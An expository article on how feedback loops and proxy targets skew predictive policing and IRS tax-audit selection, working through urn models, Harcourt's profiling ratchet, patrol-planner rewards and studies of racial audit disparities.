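If the natural preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 1, a lead of 11 adopters outweighs the preference. Until then the lead wanders like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Eventually one technology gets 11 ahead, and everyone chooses it from then on. Sergeants in a police force could likewise all end up choosing the same option if some favoured A and others B, and each deferred to the computer once the gap between the two scores was large enough.

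Small corrections have little effect on a locked-in system. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, makes this point about ordinary taxes and subsidies, and it also applies to police records. Suppose an auditor adds 100 incidents in B that the force had failed to record. Under the proportional rule, a file of 660 incidents in A and 440 in B becomes 660 and 540, and A's share of patrols drops at once from 60 to 55 per cent. Under the top-ranked rule, a file of 1,060 and 40 becomes 1,060 and 140, and every patrol still goes to A, because the auditor would have to add more than 1,020 incidents for B to rank first.

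Ranking districts by discoveries per check, instead of by total records, solves only part of the problem. Suppose 10 per cent of checks would find a breach in either district. An agency has made 100 checks in A and found ten breaches, but has made only 20 checks in B and found one. At this rate, 20 checks find one breach or none about 40 per cent of the time. The agency now estimates the rates at 10 and 5 per cent and sends all its inspectors to A, so it makes no further checks in B that could correct the estimate. If it had found three breaches in B, it would have sent inspectors there next, and further checks would have brought the estimate down from 15 per cent towards the true rate. Sending inspectors only to the top-ranked district therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates.

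Complete lock-in is an extreme case. Most forces have more than one patrol and also receive reports from victims. Rotterdam added a random sample to the welfare recipients its model picked. A model with hundreds of variables can also apply what it learns about one person to another. Even so, an agency that checks only the top of a ranked list is much closer to the 1,060 and 40 case than to the urn.

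### Harcourt's ratchet

Police can produce a similar divergence without a computer. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) shows this with a thought experiment about racial profiling in a city roughly the size of New York. The city has two million men aged 15 to 40, a quarter of whom belong to a minority. Harcourt assumes that the minority offends at a higher rate, 4.95 per cent against 2.02, and so accounts for 45 per cent of offenders. The police stop 150,000 young men a year. In the first year they direct 45 per cent of the stops at the minority, its share of offenders. Each year afterwards they set the minority's share of stops to its share of the previous year's jail admissions. Harcourt also assumes that every extra person jailed means one fewer offender at large in that group.

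| Year | Minority share of stops | Minority offending rate | Majority offending rate | Minority share of admissions | Total admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 4.95% | 2.02% | 66.8% | 5,005 |
| 2 | 66.8% | 4.65% | 2.06% | 82.0% | 5,685 |
| 3 | 82.0% | 4.09% | 2.14% | 89.7% | 5,610 |
| 4 | 89.7% | 3.46% | 2.25% | 93.0% | 5,000 |
| 5 | 93.0% | 2.90% | 2.38% | 94.2% | 4,294 |

If the police had ignored race, the minority would have made up 25 per cent of the stops and 45 per cent of 4,125 admissions. Harcourt calls the growing disproportion a ratchet.

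Admissions already reflect the difference in offending, because each stop of a minority man is more likely to lead to jail. When the police use admissions to set the next year's stops, they count that difference again, and they repeat this every year. The ratio of minority to majority stops is therefore multiplied each year by the ratio of the two offending rates, which starts at about 2.5.

Harcourt writes that the same result would follow with equal offending if police devoted more and more of their resources to the minority. The increase is essential because with equal rates the multiplier is one, so a force that merely copies last year's proportions will keep its disparity without enlarging it, like the urn. His own figures reach this point after the fifth year, when the offending rates are 2.46 per cent for the minority and 2.52 per cent for the majority. A difference in offending no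 longer drives the ratchet, but 94 per cent of the people going to jail still come from the minority. He also describes the stops as catching more people every year, but in his tables the total peaks in the second year and then falls.

Profiling can greatly change the makeup of the jail population while detecting very little extra crime, even when offending rates differ only modestly. Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* summarises an example from Harcourt's 2007 book *Against Prediction*, in which the minority is a fifth of the population and 8 per cent of its members offend, compared with 6 per cent of the majority. Profiling raises the number of successful searches per 10,000 from 640 to 680, and the minority's share of those caught from 25 to 47 per cent.

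Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, argues that the ratchet requires the police to make an obvious logical mistake. If they want as many successful stops as possible and believe that one group offends more, they should target only that group from the start, instead of moving towards it year by year. This is a fair criticism of the ratchet as a model of rational policing, but it is less reassuring about the disparity, since Margalioth's efficient police would reach the extreme in the first year. Real organisations also do plan from last year's figures. Harcourt had considered the suggestion that police could fix the proportion once, and asked whether they should use the figure from 1926 (23.1 per cent), 1982 (45.8 per cent) or 1991 (51.8 per cent).

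Margalioth's other main objection is that the argument assumes zero deterrence. If being watched by the police makes men in the minority offend less, and not being watched makes men in the majority offend more, the multiplier shrinks towards one and could fall below it, in which case the disparity would start to narrow. Harcourt conceded in 2003 that this could happen, and that an organised drug ring, for instance, might switch to couriers who don't fit the profile. He thought the effect would be small for offences such as drug possession and gun carrying, where there is far more crime than the police can deal with. In his later book he used deterrence as an argument against profiling. As Shalizi explains in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, the majority is the larger group, so a small rise in its offending can outweigh a large fall in the minority's and increase total crime. Shalizi adds that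 nobody knows how strongly offending responds to policing in the controversial cases, although both sides' arguments depend on it.

A more basic problem is the assumption that stops of minority men succeed more often. Harcourt cites New York figures from 1998 and early 1999, when police made one arrest for every 9.5 African Americans they stopped and one for every 7.9 white people. Those figures give a multiplier of about 0.83, which reverses the ratchet. If 45 per cent of stops fell on the minority one year, about 40 per cent would the next. Harcourt set the figures aside because he assumed that police were already stopping so many minority men on weak grounds that the success rate of those stops had fallen. He may well be right, but then something other than the previous year's arrests was determining whom police stopped.

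## When small differences grow and when they fade

Harcourt's ratchet started with one group about two and a half times as likely to offend as the other. A much smaller difference is enough in the urn model. Ensign and colleagues showed that if a patrol discovers an incident on 10 per cent of visits to district A and 11 per cent of visits to district B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B. This happens however many records the districts start with, provided each has at least one.

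### Ten per cent against eleven

District B has 11 of every 21 incidents, so its fair share of patrols is 52.4 per cent if patrols should match crime. Suppose the file starts out even and each district gets half the patrols. B then supplies 52.4 per cent of new discoveries, and its share of the file starts rising towards its true share of incidents. But once B has 52.4 per cent of the file, it also gets 52.4 per cent of the patrols. Each of those patrols finds slightly more than a patrol in A, so B supplies 54.8 per cent of the next discoveries. The difference in offending counts twice, as in Harcourt's tables, because it affects both where patrols are sent and how much each one finds. When B has 90 per cent of the file, it supplies 90.8 per cent of new discoveries. Its share of discoveries stays slightly ahead of its share of the file until B has the whole file.

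The proof rests on a theorem about urns that Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, sets out. If x is A's share of the file, the direction in which it tends to move is given by

f(x) = (λ_B − λ_A) · x · (x − 1)

where λ_A and λ_B are the discovery rates. The share can only settle where f is zero, which here means at 0 or 1, and of those two it settles where f slopes downwards, so that a small push away gets reversed. When λ_B is larger, that point is x = 0, and A ends up with nothing.

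This is runaway amplification, not path dependence. Early luck decided the final split when the rates were equal, but when they are unequal, the starting records and early luck affect only how long the process takes, which can be very long. A result in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* implies that B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two rates. The table applies that rule to a typical run that starts with 100 records in each district. Early luck moves individual runs a few points either way.

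| Records on file | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 61% |
| 200,000 | 66% |
| 1.4 million | 70% |
| 3.5 trillion | 90% |

Collecting 1.4 million records at these rates takes about 13 million patrols. At 100 patrols a day in the two districts, that would take about 360 years.

Over any practical timescale, uneven starting records therefore influence the urn more than a one-point difference in offending does, even though they make no difference in the limit. If the file starts with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B, B typically overtakes A only when there are about 7,000 records. Until then, the force sends more patrols to A, the district with less crime.

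### Why forgetting speeds up the process

The urn model changes more slowly over time because each new record counts for less as the file grows. A model that discards old records or gives them less weight doesn't slow down in this way.

Harcourt's police are an extreme example because they looked only at the previous year. If a force starts with equal patrols in A and B and each year divides them in proportion to the previous year's discoveries, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10 per cent a year. B has 70 per cent of the patrols after nine years and 90 per cent after 23. PredPol gives recent incidents extra weight, so it should fall between this example and the ordinary urn.

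Forgetting also gives luck more influence over the final result. Suppose the file always holds 20 records, ten for each district at the start, and every new discovery replaces an old record picked at random. B ends up with all the records in about 72 per cent of runs, and A does in the other 28 per cent, although it has less crime. With 200 records instead of 20, A ends up with all of them in fewer than one run in 10,000.

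How long a takeover takes depends heavily on how quickly the model forgets. In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms model people who repeatedly choose companions and prefer those they have met before. They prove that a population of six always breaks up eventually into two closed groups of three. In simulations, all 1,000 populations broke up when people discounted the past by half at every step, but none of the 1,000 had broken up after a million steps when people discounted it by a fifth. A companion paper, *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*, describes how a process that forgets slowly behaves for a long time like one that never forgets, "and then abruptly falls into a trap". A simulated year of stable patrols is therefore weak evidence that the patrols would stay stable.

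### Reports from the public

Reported incidents change the outcome. Ensign and colleagues add them in a mixed version of the urn, using their weights for discovered and reported incidents. Suppose that residents report incidents at the same rates at which patrols discover them, and that each type has a weight of one half. A day on which the officer visits A then adds λ_A to A's count on average, half of it from the patrol and half from reports, and λ_B/2 to B's count, from reports alone. A day in B adds λ_A/2 and λ_B. Putting these amounts into Renlund's theorem, A's long-run share x is the solution of

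(λ_B − λ_A) · x² − 2λ_B · x + λ_A = 0

that lies between 0 and 1, which is

x = (λ_B − √(λ_A² − λ_A·λ_B + λ_B²)) / (λ_B − λ_A)

With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, B now gets 53.6 per cent of the patrols instead of all of them, close to its true 52.4. With rates of 20 per cent in A and 10 in B, A gets 73.2 per cent, against a true share of 66.7. (Readers who check this against the original paper should know that the sign in its printed solution fits only one ordering of the two rates.)

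The same calculation works for other weights.

| Weight on reports | Share of the 11% district, against a 10% one | Share of the 20% district, against a 10% one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.25 | 55.9% | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.9 | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 66.7% |

Giving reports a small weight is enough to stop the one-point difference from growing out of control, but a district with twice the crime of the other still gets far too many patrols. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can weaken the runaway effect but cannot remove it on their own.

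Reports also gradually reduce a bias in the starting records, which discoveries alone never do. For example, districts A and B may have equal offending but start with 60 and 40 records in the file. If reports carry half the weight, A at first supplies 53 per cent of new entries while holding 60 per cent of the file, so its share falls. By the time the file has grown to 1,000 records, A's share is about 52 per cent.

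All this assumes that people in both districts report equally readily. If offending is equal but residents of A report twice as many of the incidents they suffer, A ends up with two-thirds of the patrols. This holds however little weight the reports carry, as long as they carry some, because with equal offending, patrol discoveries reproduce the split already in the records and only the reports change it. So the unequal reporting that Akpinar and her co-authors examined in Bogotá would determine the long-run allocation, even in a system that relied mainly on patrol discoveries.

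Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on the Oakland drug data that Lum and Isaac had assembled. They started it with police records from three areas, which had 609, 379 and 7 incidents, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. In the simulation, police went to the area with 609 incidents far more often than its share of the estimated drug use would justify. The feedback problem also appeared when they used PredPol's formula, in 300 runs of one simulated year each.

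An area with few records can stay behind an area with many, even if it has more crime. Suppose the area with seven records really had 10 per cent more drug crime than the area with 609. Under the growth rule above, it would not catch up until each area had around 10²² records, so in practice it never would. Even with twice as much drug crime, it would typically need more than 50,000 records to catch up.

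### Does one more patrol raise or lower the count?

The urn model assumes that sending an extra patrol to an area leads to more recorded incidents there. If it does, the loop reinforces itself, because the new records attract further patrols. If an extra patrol instead reduces the incidents recorded later, the loop corrects itself, because the system responds to the lower count by sending officers elsewhere. So to predict what a feedback loop will do, it helps to know first whether extra patrols raise or lower recorded incidents, which can differ between offences in the same city.

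Deterrence is the main reason it might be negative. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) estimated the effects of hiring more police in 242 large American cities between 1981 and 2018. Cities may hire when they expect more crime, which makes a simple comparison misleading. One of the paper's two methods therefore used federal grants that paid for new officers at different times in different places. The other corrected for errors in the official counts of officers and gave similar results. Each additional officer prevented between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides, and arrests for the most serious offences, such as robbery and burglary, fell. But each officer also made between 7 and 22 additional arrests for low-level offences, mainly drug possession and breaches of liquor laws, and this increase was 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black residents.

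A model that learns from homicides would therefore tend to receive fewer records after a city adds police, and a model that learns from drug arrests would receive more. These estimates concern the size of a city's whole force, and moving a patrol between streets may have different effects. (The section on deployed police systems gives the economist Jabri's estimates for patrols directed by a prediction program.) The citywide estimates still give some support to PredPol's chief executive, who distinguished burglary and car theft from drug crime, and to the critics who used drug crime as their test.

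Even a positive sign doesn't mean that a difference will grow until it dominates. What matters then is how strongly the records respond, and a rough formula makes this easier to see. Suppose that

new records in B ÷ new records in A = m · (patrols in B ÷ patrols in A)^e

where m is the ratio of the true offence rates and e measures the response. If e is 1, doubling the ratio of patrols doubles the ratio of new records. That is the urn with discovered incidents only, in which any m above 1 ends with B getting everything. If e is below 1, and the force divides its patrols in proportion to its records, the ratio settles at m^(1/(1 − e)). With m at 1.1, B ends up with 72 per cent of patrols when e is 0.9, and with 55 per cent when e is 0.5. It gets its true 52.4 per cent when e is zero, meaning that patrols have no effect on the records. When e is −0.5, because patrols deter more than they discover,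 B gets 51.6 per cent, slightly less than its share of the crime would justify.

Public reports, limited capacity and overlap between officers all push e down. An officer who spends the afternoon processing one arrest can't record what happens on the next corner, and the fifth officer on a street mostly sees what the other four have already seen. Additional patrols in a heavily patrolled district therefore eventually add few records. If each officer has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a given crime, the first officer raises the chance that somebody notices it from zero to 50 per cent, the second to 75 and the third to 87.5. The sixth adds less than two points.

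The formula also assumes the force allocates patrols in proportion to the records. A force that sends every patrol to the top-ranked district can lock in its first choice even when e is well below 1.

### Baltimore over 300 days

In real cities, crime also shifts for reasons unrelated to policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Semsar and colleagues, is useful because it runs the feedback loop on a real sequence of crimes instead of fixed rates. It also compares predictive policing with what a police force would probably do otherwise. Most simulations have instead compared PredPol with an ideal allocation that no city has.

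The alternative is hot spots policing, in which a department maps recent crimes and sends officers where the crimes are densest. Semsar and colleagues represented it with kernel density estimation (KDE), which spreads each past crime into a small smooth hill on the map and adds up the hills. They ran one version with a month of crime history and another with the same longer history that PredPol received, starting at a year.

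The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and lasted 300 days. The first day's patrols depended on all the earlier crimes in the city's database. After that, a real crime entered the system's data only if an officer in the neighbourhood detected it (the 50 per cent chance per officer described above) or, in some settings, if a member of the public reported it (a 40 per cent chance). Each morning the program added the previous day's known crimes to its history and placed the officers again. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether the public reported crimes, and whether the system used all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

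They measured racial disparity by comparing the average share of police in mainly Black and mainly White neighbourhoods, and by comparing police relative to crime. They also measured how unevenly police were spread across individual neighbourhoods, regardless of race.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol did rather well. It detected the largest proportion of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings, and in six it had the smallest gap in police relative to crime. It spread police most evenly across neighbourhoods in six. Feedback also affected hot spots policing. The version with one month of data spread police least evenly across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, and the version with more data usually had the largest racial gaps.

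The trends were less favourable to PredPol. Its allocation across neighbourhoods became more uneven in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month version of hot spots policing and three for the version with a longer history. The racial gap in police relative to crime widened in six settings for PredPol, four for the one-month version and six for the longer one. PredPol deteriorated fastest on most measures. By the last day, hot spots policing with the longer history was detecting the most crime in six settings.

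The simulation's 300 days are too short to show whether PredPol's early advantage lasts. It is also unclear how much of the deterioration came from feedback, because the researchers did not include a run in which the system learned of every crime whether or not an officer was there. Some of the change could reflect where crime happened in 2019. They stopped at 300 days partly because shifts in the underlying crime would have made the cause of any further change even harder to identify. Because the simulated patrols never deterred anyone, the self-correcting case could not occur.

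The direction of the drift is the most surprising result. PredPol moved police towards Black neighbourhoods when it learned from aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it learned from all recorded crimes. In the latter case, the places that most often received too many police relative to crime were mainly White areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, so a drift towards White neighbourhoods could narrow the racial gap for a while. Wherever a gap did shrink, police were moving towards the group that had started with fewer. Semsar and colleagues suspect that some of these gaps would have closed and then reopened in the other direction.

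They also describe how changing crime patterns can interrupt a feedback loop. If residents of a previously quiet neighbourhood start reporting more crime, the model gradually moves officers there and the old concentration weakens. Officers there then begin to find crimes themselves, and a new concentration builds up. In the two-district urn with fixed rates, B's advantage always works in the same direction, but in Baltimore the bias could subside and return.

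### Model or data

Researchers disagree about whether a prediction model creates this kind of bias or passes on a bias in its data. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, tried to settle the question by giving PredPol's algorithm data with no pattern. They placed crimes at random on a grid of 1,600 cells, with every cell equally likely. By default, 30 per cent of crimes entered the records, but the simulated police raised that percentage in cells where the model predicted more crime.

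The feedback loop was visible by the tenth day. After 48 days, the cells had separated into a heavily policed group and a largely ignored one, although crime was still spread evenly across the grid. Cells that happened to have a burst of crime early on attracted police, who recorded more of the crime there, which kept the predictions high. Chapman and colleagues blame the aftershock theory built into the model, arguing that a model that assumes clusters will produce them.

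Their further tests suggest a narrower conclusion. When they ran PredPol without any records generated by police, it usually classified the random crime as random, and no hot spots formed. When the public already reported a larger share of the crime and police added little, the cells did not separate either, as expected from the mixed urn. So the aftershock formula produced the loop only when police presence raised the number of recorded crimes. A run based on police data for Hackney, a London borough that the paper places in Kent, was inconclusive because there were too few crimes per cell.

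Semsar and colleagues similarly object that the test without police records changed the data but not the model, so it can't show that the model was at fault. They also argue that hot spots were bound to appear because only the ten top-ranked areas received police. The second criticism doesn't match the published method, in which the chance of recording a crime rose gradually with the prediction across the whole grid.

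The Baltimore simulation provided a better test of the model's contribution by changing the model while keeping the feedback loop. Across the same eight settings, the distribution of police across neighbourhoods became more uneven in all eight with PredPol but in only three with the slower form of hot spots policing, so the choice of model clearly affects how readily a bias grows. The data had at least as much influence on who bore the bias, since replacing assaults with all crimes was enough to shift PredPol's drift from Black neighbourhoods to White ones.

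## Rewards that count the wrong thing

In the urn, the model went wrong because it received no records from places without patrols. A system with plenty of data from everywhere can still send officers to the wrong place if the number it maximises is a poor stand-in for what the force wants. This stand-in is called a proxy reward. Arrests, for example, are commonly used as a proxy for public safety.

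Reinforcement learning forces designers to write the reward down. Repasky, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch*, describe a planner for patrol cars that has the usual four parts. The state is everything the planner takes into account at a given moment: where each car is, how long it will be busy, and where callers are waiting and for how long. An action moves a free car to a neighbouring point on the map or sends it to a caller. The reward after each step is

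R = −(response times of incidents assigned in this step + 2 × waiting times of incidents dropped from a full queue)

so every minute that a caller waits makes the reward worse. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The planner keeps an estimate of the total that will follow from each action in each state. After every step it moves that estimate towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its best estimate for the next state. An audit planner would work the same way, with the unaudited returns and the remaining budget as the state and the choice of a return as the action.

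Suppose the reward were one point per arrest and the discount factor γ were 0.9. A car that parks outside a jeweller's and scares off a burglar would earn nothing, while one that waits round the corner and arrests the burglar one step later would earn 0.9, so the planner would learn to wait round the corner.

### Five ways to score a shift

In this invented example, a force has one spare car and five ways to use it for a shift.

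| Use of the car | Arrests | Arrests per search | Fines | Average response time | Assaults prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search people in the station square | 8 | 20% | $400 | 9 min | 0.1 |
| Watch one known dealer | 1 | 100% | $0 | 10 min | 0 |
| Run a speed trap | 0 | no searches | $6,000 | 12 min | 0 |
| Wait at a central crossroads | 0 | no searches | $0 | 4 min | 0.1 |
| Park by the bars at closing time | 2 | 50% | $200 | 7 min | 0.5 |

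Each reward leads the planner to different choices. A reward for arrests favours offences that officers can find easily and in large numbers. Chalfin and colleagues found that additional officers mostly make low-level arrests, so a planner rewarded for arrests would earn most of its reward from drug possession and liquor offences. Rewarding the hit rate, meaning the share of checks that find something, favours making only a few checks that are very likely to find something. Rewarding money favours offences that carry large fines, or people who pay without contesting the fine.

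A response-time reward gives credit only for answering people who call, though it seems the most harmless of the five. In the Bogotá districts where about one victim in eight reported the crime, a planner could score well while doing nothing for the victims who didn't report it.

Harm prevented is closest to what most people want from the police, but it is the hardest to measure because prevented assaults don't appear in crime reports. A force would have to estimate it by comparing similar places with and without patrols. It could also train a reward model to imitate people's judgements of good patrols, but that has its own problems.

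### What researchers reward

The literature review in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* describes several patrol planners that differ mainly in their rewards. One earns points when a patrol is present at a crime and loses points when a crime happens with no patrol there. Another is rewarded both for responding successfully to incidents and for keeping disruption to the patrol schedule low. A third earns points for driving along high-risk roads, but fewer each time it returns to the same road.

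In a simulation, the program has the location of every crime. A real police force would have to use recorded crimes instead, and would probably take each road's risk from police files too. The bias that simulations leave out could therefore enter through the reward on the first day of use. The first planner also has a milder form of the jeweller's problem, because deterring a crime neither raises nor lowers its reward.

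Few of these studies test fairness. Repasky and colleagues did, and when they included equity in the reward, their planner responded more evenly to groups of different sizes. This kind of fairness concerns how quickly police respond to calls, so a planner could achieve it even if the officers it directed stopped one group far more often than another.

Their evidence comes from simulations, some based on real calls for service. Semsar and colleagues list field evaluations of policing software in Los Angeles, Kent and Memphis, but none of these is among the reinforcement-learning studies they review. We can therefore still only infer how a learned patrol planner would behave in a working police force.

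### Two places and a perfect explorer

A planner that only goes where it expects the most reward can miss a better place. The usual remedy is exploration, which means checking some cases the model doesn't rank highly in order to learn about them. But exploration can't fix a biased reward, as an example with two places shows.

Officers come across a violation on 30 per cent of visits to place A and 25 per cent of visits to place B. A is a nightlife district, where officers send many offenders home with a warning and record only 60 per cent of violations. B is a shopping street, where store managers insist on paperwork and officers record 90 per cent. The planner earns one point per recorded violation, so its average rewards are

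A: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18
B: 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225

and it settles on B, although A has more violations. This happens even if it explores perfectly and visits both places as often as anyone could wish.

More data makes the mistake more likely. After 100 visits to each place, B has the higher average reward about 79 per cent of the time, so A still has a fair chance of coming out ahead by luck. After 1,000 visits to each, B has the higher average more than 99 per cent of the time.

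If officers recorded every violation but had never been to A, the problem would be missing data, and a few hundred visits would probably reveal A's higher violation rate. The planner would then switch to A. In the biased case, more visits wouldn't change the planner's choice, because 0.18 and 0.225 are already accurate estimates of the rewards. The planner would choose B whatever records it started with, so this isn't path dependence, and it doesn't require a feedback loop.

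The error would not show up in the force's own statistics. If the force moved 1,000 visits from A to B, recorded violations would rise from 180 to 225, but the violations that officers dealt with would fall from 300 to 250.

Dividing by the recording rates would give the true rates, 0.30 and 0.25, but the planner can't work out the recording rates from its rewards. A reward of 0.18 could equally mean a true rate of 20 per cent with 90 per cent recorded. The force would need an outside measurement, such as a count by an observer who rides along. Small differences in recording do no harm here, since the planner would choose correctly if officers recorded more than 75 per cent of violations in A.

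### Tax audits and income

American tax audits offer the best evidence on what happens when an enforcer changes its target. The audit models are supervised, so they have a prediction target instead of a reward, but the target has the same role because the tax office audits whoever scores highest on it.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, by Black and colleagues, compares targets using about 71,900 of the IRS's random research audits from 2010 to 2014, which checked returns almost line by line. The researchers trained models on three-quarters of the returns. They used the remaining quarter to simulate auditing the top-ranked 0.644 per cent of taxpayers, which was the average audit rate in those years.

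| Target | Type of model | Audits that found no significant error | Underreported tax found | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of understating tax by over $200 | Linear, similar to the IRS's traditional method | 12.8% | $6.07bn | $0.21bn |
| Chance of understating tax by over $200 | Random forest (many decision trees) | 3.5% | $3.05bn | $0.08bn |
| Expected amount understated | Random forest | 23.3% | $10.22bn | $0.50bn |

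The model with the best hit rate found the least money. It mostly selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody in the top fifth, where tax returns are complicated and errors are harder to predict with confidence. Switching the target to dollars moved audits towards high earners and more than tripled the tax found, but it also led to audits of many more people who had done nothing wrong.

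Changing the target worked much better than keeping the first one and adding standard fairness constraints, which Black and colleagues also tried. When they required the model to catch the same share of noncompliant taxpayers at every income level, the tax found fell to $0.69 billion, and the model still audited too few of the highest earners.

A third target, the tax found per dollar spent, undid the shift towards high earners. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by post. With a budget of $125 million, ranking taxpayers this way sent nearly all the audits to people on lower incomes. This strategy found an estimated $21.1 billion, more than any other. That figure is probably too high, because it combines the cost of ordinary audits, many of them quick postal checks, with the errors found by line-by-line research audits.

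All these results come from simulations. The researchers did not have the IRS's actual models, and random audits are known to miss some evasion by the rich.

### Tax audits and race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) begins with the 780,627 ordinary audits of 2014 returns. Because the IRS does not record race, the researchers estimated each filer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, and calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways.

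The first method weights each return by the estimated probability that the filer is Black. It understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black filers more. The second method fits a straight line relating audits to that probability. It overstates the gap if, within each race, people with higher probabilities face more audits. About 2.5 million matched voter records from North Carolina, which include race, suggested that both conditions hold, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

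Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which low- and middle-income workers can receive even when it exceeds the tax they owe. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Software chose most of the returns to audit, and it did not use race. Larger errors did not explain the gap either, since Black claimants were audited more often than others who had underreported similar amounts.

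To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants, again using the random audits. They compared selecting people for overclaimed refundable credits, the target of the IRS's main EITC audit program, with selecting them for total underreported tax from any source. For each target, they ranked people once by a model's predictions and once by the true amounts, which no tax office could know in advance.

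| Basis for choosing claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap because the two targets select returns with different mistakes. Of the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80 per cent wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, an error more common among Black claimants. Lower marriage rates probably contribute, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner and helps to support the partner's child often can't claim that child. Of the returns with the largest total underreporting, 86 per cent hid business income, and the people who hid the most were disproportionately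 not Black.

Prediction errors widen the gap from 1.08 percentage points, when the simulation ranks people by true overclaims, to 1.75, when it ranks them by predicted overclaims. One likely reason is that the birth records used to check claims are more often missing the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. Better data could reduce this increase, but the 1.08 points would remain as long as the IRS looked for overclaimed credits.

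Neither target gives equal audit rates, and anyone who objects to the first gap has to justify the second, in which other claimants face nearly four times the rate. The argument for the second is that its audits find more money. At the same audit rate, audits selected by the model that predicted total underreporting found an average of $10,164 per return, against $5,952 for the model that predicted overclaims. The argument for focusing on credits is partly cost. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so switching to total underreporting would multiply examination costs roughly tenfold. According to the researchers, the additional tax found would still exceed the additional cost, but a tax office would first need trained examiners.

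Political pressure also favours the cheaper target. In a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), a subcommittee on audit disparities wrote that reports of improper EITC payments had led watchdogs and Congress to push for more audits of claimants. That pressure may well return, because the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*).

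### What the IRS has changed

The IRS (2023) told Congress that it had adjusted how its risk scores use information about where children live, and that it would pilot two alternative selection methods and publish the results. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) gives the details. The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024. One pilot would replace the existing rules with machine learning. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for doubtful business expenses on returns that claim credits, following the finding by Elzayn and colleagues. The division responsible started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before.

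Cutting the number of audits reduces the number of unfair ones, but it doesn't change what the IRS selects for. If the IRS halved both 2014 audit rates, the rate would be 1.50 per cent for Black claimants and 0.52 per cent for others, and the ratio would stay the same. TIGTA found that the agency had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

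Since then the IRS has lost many of the people it would need. By May 2025 more than a quarter of its key tax examiners and revenue officers had left, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the IRS research group, which estimates taxpayers' race for the disparity analysis, lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. The IRS still plans to use more AI, though *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some existing uses. A shortage of examiners could easily lead it to return to cheap postal audits.

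Those audits have a problem much like the one in the two-place example. If a claimant doesn't answer the letter, the IRS generally disallows the credit and counts the case as noncompliance. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75 per cent of postal EITC audits ended this way because of no reply, an inadequate reply or undeliverable mail. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* warns that the responsible division uses past results to plan new audits, so it could favour the kinds of return whose filers don't respond over those with confirmed errors. Elzayn and colleagues note that non-response is more common among Black taxpayers and doesn't necessarily mean the claimant was ineligible.

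Suppose 20 out of 100 claimants are ineligible in each of two groups, and the IRS catches them all. In the first group, whose members move house often, 40 per cent of the eligible claimants never answer the audit letter, compared with 10 per cent in the second. The IRS counts these claimants as noncompliant too, so it records 52 cases in the first group and 28 in the second. Further audits of the same kind would only reproduce the difference.

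### The hit-rate test

Courts and researchers sometimes use hit rates to look for discrimination, as well as to judge performance. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) traces this kind of "outcome test" to the economist Gary Becker. If officers find drugs in 10 per cent of the cars they search from one group and 30 per cent from another, they could find more by moving searches to the second group. If they don't, that suggests they are willing to search the first group on weaker grounds.

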